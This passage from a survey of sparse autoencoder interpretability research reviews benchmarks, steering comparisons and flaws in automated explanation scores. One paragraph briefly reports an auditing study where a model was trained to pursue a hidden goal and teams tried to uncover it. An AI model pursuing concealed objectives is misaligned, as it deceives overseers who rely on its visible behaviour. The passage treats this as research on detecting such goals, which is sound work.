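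This shows how well at least one dictionary can do, which gives a rare high reference point. But it works only where someone knows the relevant properties, and the model might represent even a simple task in ways nobody has listed.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluates more than 200 SAEs using the usual measures of reconstruction, a detection test of written explanations, and several practical tasks. In sparse probing, a classifier must recognise a concept from only a few features. Another test removes the features connected with gender from a classifier of professions and checks whether the classifier stops relying on gender. Other tests check whether removing features erases dangerous knowledge without harming other knowledge, and whether an edit can change one fact about a city without changing the others.

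SAEs that did better on the usual measures did not reliably do better on the practical ones. Matryoshka SAEs, whose first few features must give a rough reconstruction on their own, were slightly worse at reconstruction but much better at separating concepts, so a developer who looked only at reconstruction would have rejected them. But a benchmark that mainly ranks SAEs against one another can't show whether a user should choose an SAE at all.

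In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) features help classifiers detect concepts from a model's activity. They compared classifiers trained on these features with standard methods such as logistic regression on the original coordinates, a linear probe. They used four difficult conditions: few examples, classes of very unequal size, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. These conditions should favour SAEs, because a classifier with little to learn from ought to benefit from features that already match concepts.

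SAE features did best on some datasets. The researchers also addressed the more useful question of whether adding SAEs helps someone who already has the standard methods, by comparing a set of methods with and without them. They found no consistent improvement.

### Steering towards a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of making a model write about a chosen concept while it follows an unrelated instruction. A language model gives each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero, so a method cannot win by just repeating the concept's name.

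The simplest competitor is to ask for the concept in the prompt. Another is difference-in-means, which averages the activity on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it:

*d* = mean(*x* with concept) − mean(*x* without concept).

Prompting steered Gemma-2-2B and 9B best, followed by fine-tuning. Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detecting concepts. SAEs were not competitive at either task, even though the benchmark takes its concepts from written descriptions of SAE features, so every concept has a feature that supposedly represents it.

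The descriptions may partly explain the poor results. A label that describes only what activates a feature may well not match what the model produces when the feature is raised. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) reported large gains in steering the 9B model after discarding features with little effect on the output tokens.

Liu and colleagues found no such gain when they applied this filter to 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B with AxBench's rules. The average steering score was 0.140 out of 2 without a filter and, calculated from their figures, about 6 percent lower with it. Selecting features with the help of their own descriptions gave a score 23 percent higher than using no filter, or about 0.17, averaged over stricter and looser selections. The two studies used different models, judges, instructions and rules for choosing the steering strength, and Liu and colleagues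 warn that absolute scores depend on such details.

So better descriptions help in choosing features for steering, but most of the difficulty remained in this experiment. Strong steering also damaged the text. Scores fell at strengths above 2, and at 3 or higher the model mostly repeated itself.

### What losing to a baseline means

Critics conclude that readable features have not yet proved useful. They argue that if a feature isolates a concept the model uses, it should help someone detect or promote that concept. They consider it fair to compare sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with a method that needs only a few labelled examples and a subtraction, and they see little reason for users to spend compute on training an SAE that performs worse.

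Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reply in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that each of the winning methods starts from a concept somebody has already named. Nobody can write a prompt for an unsuspected concept, or collect examples of it. An SAE produces its features without needing a named concept, so those features could give people ideas to check by other means.

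The distinction between discovery and detection is sound, and it limits what the benchmarks can show. A feature can help people notice something real and still be a poor detector of it. But simple methods can also be used for discovery, such as topic models, or a language model that reads two sets of texts and lists the differences. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried using SAEs to find misleading correlations and poor-quality data, which is close to discovery. The SAEs looked promising at first, but simple methods then achieved similar results.

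A blind trial offers some evidence that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are useful. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, with methods that included SAEs, analysis of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. SAEs can evidently help find a hidden goal, but a trial with four teams and several methods can't show that they were better than the alternatives.

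In 2026 the two sides still start from different premises. Liu and colleagues treat finding steerable SAE features as an unsolved problem, while He and colleagues introduce their work by calling individual features highly effective for steering. Comparisons with simple baselines support the critics when the concepts are already known, but no benchmark of similar size exists for unknown concepts. A test could give some people SAE features and others a topic model of the same texts, then count how many of each group's unexpected findings hold up on new data.

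## Checking the automatic scores themselves (2021 to 2026)

Researchers usually base an explanation on the texts that activate a component most, and those texts depend on which dataset they search. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the top sentences for one component of the language model BERT could have a clear theme in one dataset and a different clear theme in another. A researcher with only one of the datasets would have seen a consistent pattern and trusted it.

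"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors and partly to the fact that common text collections cover only narrow slices of possible English. For example, a component might add together how much a sentence is about music and how formal it is. In a collection of casual concert reviews, formality hardly varies, so the sentences that score highest are the ones most about music. In a collection of court rulings, nothing is about music, so the most formal sentences score highest. Someone who looked at only one collection would label the component "music" or "formal language" and miss that it combines the two.

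Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. If an explanation is written and tested on texts from the same collection, its automatic score doesn't show whether it holds for other kinds of text. For example, the explanation "music", written from concert reviews, would predict the component's activity on new concert reviews very well, even if the component responds to something else in other texts.

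### Scores for networks that have learned nothing

Hewitt and Liang's random tags showed how much a probe could learn by itself. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied a similar control to explanation scores. They trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of each model:

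- the real starting weights, before any training;
- random weights, with the same mean and variance as each of the trained weight matrices;
- random weights everywhere except in the embeddings (the vectors for input tokens) and the output matrix, which keep their trained values;
- the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of a token's embedding every time the token occurs.

The last version is a negative control. The word *cat* gets a different vector each time it appears, so an SAE has nothing consistent to find and explanations should be useless.

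For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 randomly chosen features and then took the fuzzing test. On the largest model, the trained network's scores overlapped with those of the three networks with untrained or random weights, while the negative control scored near chance. Detection scores were also similar across the four networks. Repeating part of the experiment with SAEs trained on ten times as much text didn't change the pattern.

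The paper's title is broader than its findings. On the smallest models, the random networks scored relatively low, and the gap between random and trained networks narrowed as the models grew. Earlier, Bricken and colleagues had found that explanation scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and Karvonen and colleagues, working on chess, had found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because its concepts are rare and closely tied to particular words, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

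Their examples show how a random network can have readable features. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature was most active on *papers*, whether in reference to abrasive papers, student essays or vehicle documents. In a version with random weights, another responded to *Christian* in both "Hans Christian Anderson" and "Christian leaders". These features respond to a token regardless of its meaning. Their activity is easy to describe and predict, so a high score is justified, but it isn't evidence that the network learned anything.

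To tell such features apart from more abstract ones, the researchers measured how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens. If *p*ₜ is the share of the activity in its top examples that falls on token *t*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ.

A feature that is active only on *papers* has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise this way. For the largest model, only the trained version had features with both high entropy and a high score. The average score did not show this difference. Entropy does not measure meaning either, because it was consistently high in the negative control, whose features mean nothing.

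Heap and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the high scores of random networks. The first is that text is already sparse and random layers preserve this sparsity. If an input is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists a few active properties and *D* contains their directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The same properties are active along new directions, which an SAE could learn instead. The second is that random layers make their input sparser. In a toy experiment, a random two-layer network turned structureless noise into output that SAEs could describe almost as sparsely as the output from structured data. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

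They also stress that SAEs may well find learned features in trained models. Their result means only that a high average score can't establish this, at least for the Pythia family.

### Scoring the same feature again

A score should also give a feature roughly the same result each time. To test this, van der Ben and colleagues changed one part of the scoring procedure at a time, using about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and the multilingual Apertus-8B. They varied four things:

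- the corpus, with two collections of general web text (the Pile and C4), Wikipedia, and computer code;
- the draw, with five random sets of ten texts from the 100 that activate a feature most;
- the explainer, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini;
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each explanation.

They summarise the results with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares the variance between features with the variance between repeated scores of the same feature:

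ICC = σ²(between) / [σ²(between) + σ²(within)].

If the variance between features is 0.03 and repeated scores of one feature have a variance of 0.01, the ICC is 0.75. If the two variances are swapped, it is 0.25. The researchers call values of at least 0.75 good and values below 0.5 poor. An estimate can fall slightly below zero when repeated scores of one feature differ more than the scores of different features. Each cell in the table lists Pythia first and Apertus second.

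| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Paraphrasing an explanation hardly changes any score except fuzzing, but all four scores are unreliable when the corpus or the draw changes. Sensitivity to the draw is the most worrying, because the draw is arbitrary and unrelated to the feature. For one Pythia feature, five draws led to nearly identical explanations, yet the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while detection stayed at 0.65. Checking that the explanations agree therefore doesn't show whether the scores are stable.

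Some of the corpus effect may be real, since a feature for programming syntax could be easy to explain on code and look meaningless on Wikipedia. But the features that scored highest on simulation also changed between the Pile and C4. Both are general web text, so features specialising in one kind of text can't easily explain that change.

The ICC is relative, so it is low whenever features have similar scores. On Pythia, the standard deviation of detection scores across features was only about 0.06 in each draw. The low ICC therefore means that detection can't rank these features, even though each score moves by only a few hundredths between draws. Fuzzing scores on Pythia averaged between 0.53 and 0.57, barely above chance, and scores are unlikely to be consistent when the scorer can hardly do the task.

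The simulation scores have a different problem. Their average over all the Pythia features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. If chance affected each feature's score independently, the average over about 240 features would typically shift by only about 0.02, so something must have changed for most features at once. Averaging over more features would not remove such a shift.

The rankings of features also changed, so the scores did not all shift by the same amount. When only the wording changed, about nine of the ten best features by simulation and detection on Apertus stayed the same. When the draw changed, the old and new sets of the ten best features by simulation, detection or purity overlapped about as little as two random sets of ten out of 250, which share 0.4 features on average. Someone who picks the best-explained features for steering or closer inspection may therefore be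 picking largely at random.

Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much of the variance in scores comes from SAE architecture. It accounted for at most 3 percent in seven of the eight combinations of score and model. The exception was detection on Apertus, for which the results table gives 15 percent and the main text gives 11 percent. The shares for architecture and the four procedural choices add up to about 100 percent, so they seem to leave out variance from differences between features and to measure only the relative contributions of architecture and procedure.

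If two kinds of SAE go through exactly the same procedure, a shift that affects both equally cancels out when their scores are compared. But a gap between scores from different papers may come entirely from differences in the corpus or the random sample.

The study tests the scores' reliability, not their validity. A perfectly repeatable score could still be just as high for a random transformer as for a trained one. The study also used only one scorer and one layer of each model. The same scorer wrote the paraphrases, which may understate how much rewording affects the scores.

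### High scores without the explanation

In the preprint *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) asked how well a simple rule could do on the same tests without using the explanation. The main data come from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with their explanations and scores. Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests of GPT-2 small use 20 windows of text in which a feature is active and five in which it isn't.

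The active windows are 17 tokens long and centred on the feature's strongest activity. In 91.3 percent of them, the peak falls on the ninth token, so that token nearly always has a mark. In the inactive windows, a program chooses which tokens to mark, and it almost never chooses the ninth. Anyone who noticed this could answer "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark.

Chen scores this rule by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of active windows it accepts and the share of inactive windows it rejects. The rule scored 0.979 over 500 random features and 1,001 stored tests, while the language models that had read the explanations scored 0.838.

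This comparison depends partly on reconstructed marks, because Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked. Chen rebuilt them from the website's code and had to infer which version of the code it had used. If the program had instead placed the marks in inactive windows at random, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models would not be significant. A second rule avoids this problem by using only the number of marks. Inactive windows have 3.6 marks on average and active ones 1.9, and the second rule scores 0.969.

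There is a simple limit on how well such rules can do. Let *P*₊ and *P*₋ be the distributions of marks in active and inactive windows, and let TV be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of mark patterns. For any rule based only on the marks,

balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2.

Suppose 90 percent of active windows have two marks and the rest have four, while inactive windows always have four. TV is then 0.9, and the best rule, which answers "yes" when a window has two marks, scores 0.95. If both kinds of window had the same distribution of marks, TV would be 0 and no rule based on the marks could beat 0.5.

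Other procedures give away the answers in different ways. The current version of delphi, the software from Paulo and colleagues, no longer centres its windows by default, but it marks the same position in every inactive window. On test items that Chen built with delphi's code, a rule based on that position scored 0.978. Delphi also reused a random seed, so 10 of the 50 test examples for each feature had already gone to the explainer. SAEBench's detection test doesn't use marks, so they can't give away the answers.

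A simulator can also get a low positive score without distinguishing between the tokens in a passage. OpenAI's published neurons come with a mixture of strongly activating and random passages, so a simulator could give every token in a passage the same value, based on how active the neuron is in that passage overall. The highest correlation it could reach this way is η, where η² is the share of the variance in activity that lies between passages. On 400 neurons, η averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's published simulations averaged 0.160. Even predicting activity only on the first five passages, which the data file lists first because they are the strongest, scores 0.227. GPT-4 can't have used this rule because it never saw that order, and Chen found the rule only after looking at the data.

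### Whether scorers use the shortcuts

The rule that a mark in the middle means "yes" works, but the language models doing the scoring did not necessarily use it, and nobody had told them about it. For the first 50 features, Chen examined the few items where the rule gave the wrong answer. Each of three language models accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 active windows without a mark in the middle, and all three rejected the five inactive windows with one. It is less clear whether the models used the number of marks. They tended to do better on features for which the counting rule also did well, which could mean that they used this cue or only that sharply defined features are easier.

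Chen also tested whether the centred windows change which features score best, using a criterion fixed in advance. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, simulated 49 features on Neuronpedia's centred windows and on longer windows cut at random offsets. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73. The centred-window scores had a weaker correlation, 0.51, with how well the middle position alone predicted activity. Chen concludes that the position cue is present but that the test does not show that it harms the rankings. The test used only one scorer and 49 features from one SAE, so it could have missed a partial change.

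Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on the centred windows to 0.331 on the random ones. The sets also differed in length and in their mix of active and inactive text, so the cue may not explain the whole drop.

On the random windows, Jev did use the explanations. Its score fell from 0.331 to 0.013 when Chen gave it explanations of other features. The score of an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell similarly, from 0.194 to 0.019, which is useful confirmation because Jev's maker doesn't disclose Jev's training data or design. Language models can therefore pass a test that lacks the position cue, although their scores may be lower.

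Models trained on the stored windows are more likely to learn the shortcut. Chen trained a small network to predict which tokens in these windows activate a feature. On new features, the network scored 0.526 when given explanations, and the same kind of network scored 0.438 without them. On natural text, the version with explanations fell to 0.193.

### Wrong labels and misleading averages

Some scores barely change when an explanation gets worse. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) brings 19 evaluation methods into one framework and proposes two sanity checks. The Missing Labels Test checks whether a score falls when some of a concept's correct labels are removed, and the Extra Labels Test checks whether it falls when wrong ones are added.

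Suppose a neuron is active on exactly the 100 texts about dogs in a collection of a million. One common score is the probability that a random text with the label "dog" activates the neuron more than a random text without it, counting ties as half. With correct labels, this probability is 1. If half the dog texts lose their labels, the unlabelled group contains 50 active texts and 999,900 inactive ones. The probability falls only to about 0.99998, even though the explanation now misses half of the texts that activate the neuron.

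A score based only on the strongest texts has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't penalize labels that are too broad. If the label is "animals" instead of "dogs", it still covers all 100 active texts, so the score stays perfect. Oikarinen and colleagues report that both approaches fail their checks, as does the top-and-random sampling used for many simulation scores. They conclude that researchers should not rely on any of these methods alone.

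Averaging over features can also hide problems. A plain average gives every feature the same weight, although some are much more active than others. Zhang and Wang define a feature's dominance on an input as its share of the total activity:

ρᵢ(*x*) = |*f*ᵢ(*x*)| / Σⱼ |*f*ⱼ(*x*)|.

In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features accounted for a median of 7.8 percent of this total, and for more than 30 percent in some SAEs. Across hundreds of SAEs, the dominant features were consistently harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another.

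Zhang and Wang propose a score that takes into account how dominant each feature is. Suppose 990 features score 0.9 and the ten most dominant score 0.6. The plain average is 0.897, but if those ten provide 30 percent of the activity, the average weighted by activity is 0.81. The weighted average better describes the active features someone will see on a typical input, though high activity doesn't guarantee that later layers use a feature.

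Rankings by importance have a related problem. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trace it to a few extremely large values in a model's activity, which can put up to 99.9 percent of the variance along a single direction. An SAE can rebuild that direction from one feature or from several features whose other effects cancel, and different training runs find different combinations. Removing one feature from a combination upsets the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, so the feature looks important.

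In five of the ten models tested, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. The two Gemma models, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variance, did not have this problem.

The same direction also inflates measures of reconstruction. For one SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B, only about 0.11 percent of the variance lies outside that direction. The SAE fails to explain 33 percent of this remainder, but that is only about 0.04 percent of the total variance (0.33 × 0.11), so the SAE appears to explain 99.96 percent.

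Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that recur in another run rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. Their study doesn't test explanation scores, but researchers often choose which features to examine by importance, so they may be explaining features that another training run would not produce.

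### Proposed controls and reporting standards

Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random networks, along with a measure of how abstract the features are. Chen recommends reporting every score alongside that of the best rule that doesn't use the explanation, and checking that the scorer does worse with a shuffled explanation. Both kinds of control are needed because each can miss problems with a score. A feature for the word *papers* in a random network would easily pass the shuffling test, because its own explanation predicts its activity much better than another feature's would. A trained network could also beat a random one on a test full of positional cues.

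Chen also proposes ways to remove the cues. Cutting windows at random offsets worked, since even the best position, chosen afterwards, scored only 0.015 as a predictor. For fuzzing, each inactive window could copy its marks from a randomly chosen active window of the same feature and length. Any rule based only on the marks would then score 0.5 on average. Chen derived this method mathematically but did not build or test a set of windows with it.

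Van der Ben and colleagues propose making scores more reliable by repeating the evaluation with several draws. They advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5, or if the top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. None of the four scores in their study reaches an ICC of 0.5 across draws.

Averaging over draws can help. If the errors are independent, the reliability of an average over *K* draws is

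*K* × ICC / [1 + (*K* − 1) × ICC].

For detection on Pythia, averaging five draws would raise the ICC from 0.18 to about 0.52, and averaging 14 would raise it to 0.75. For simulation, the ICC was around zero, so these figures give no reason to expect that any number of draws would be enough. Repeating draws is manageable for a small sample of features, since the whole draw experiment on Pythia took about 6,000 calls to a language model and six hours.

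Their reporting checklist asks for the corpus, the number of activating examples and how the researchers chose them, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. It omits the scorer, which their experiments kept fixed, and how the researchers made the inactive examples, although Chen's results suggest that readers need to know this too.
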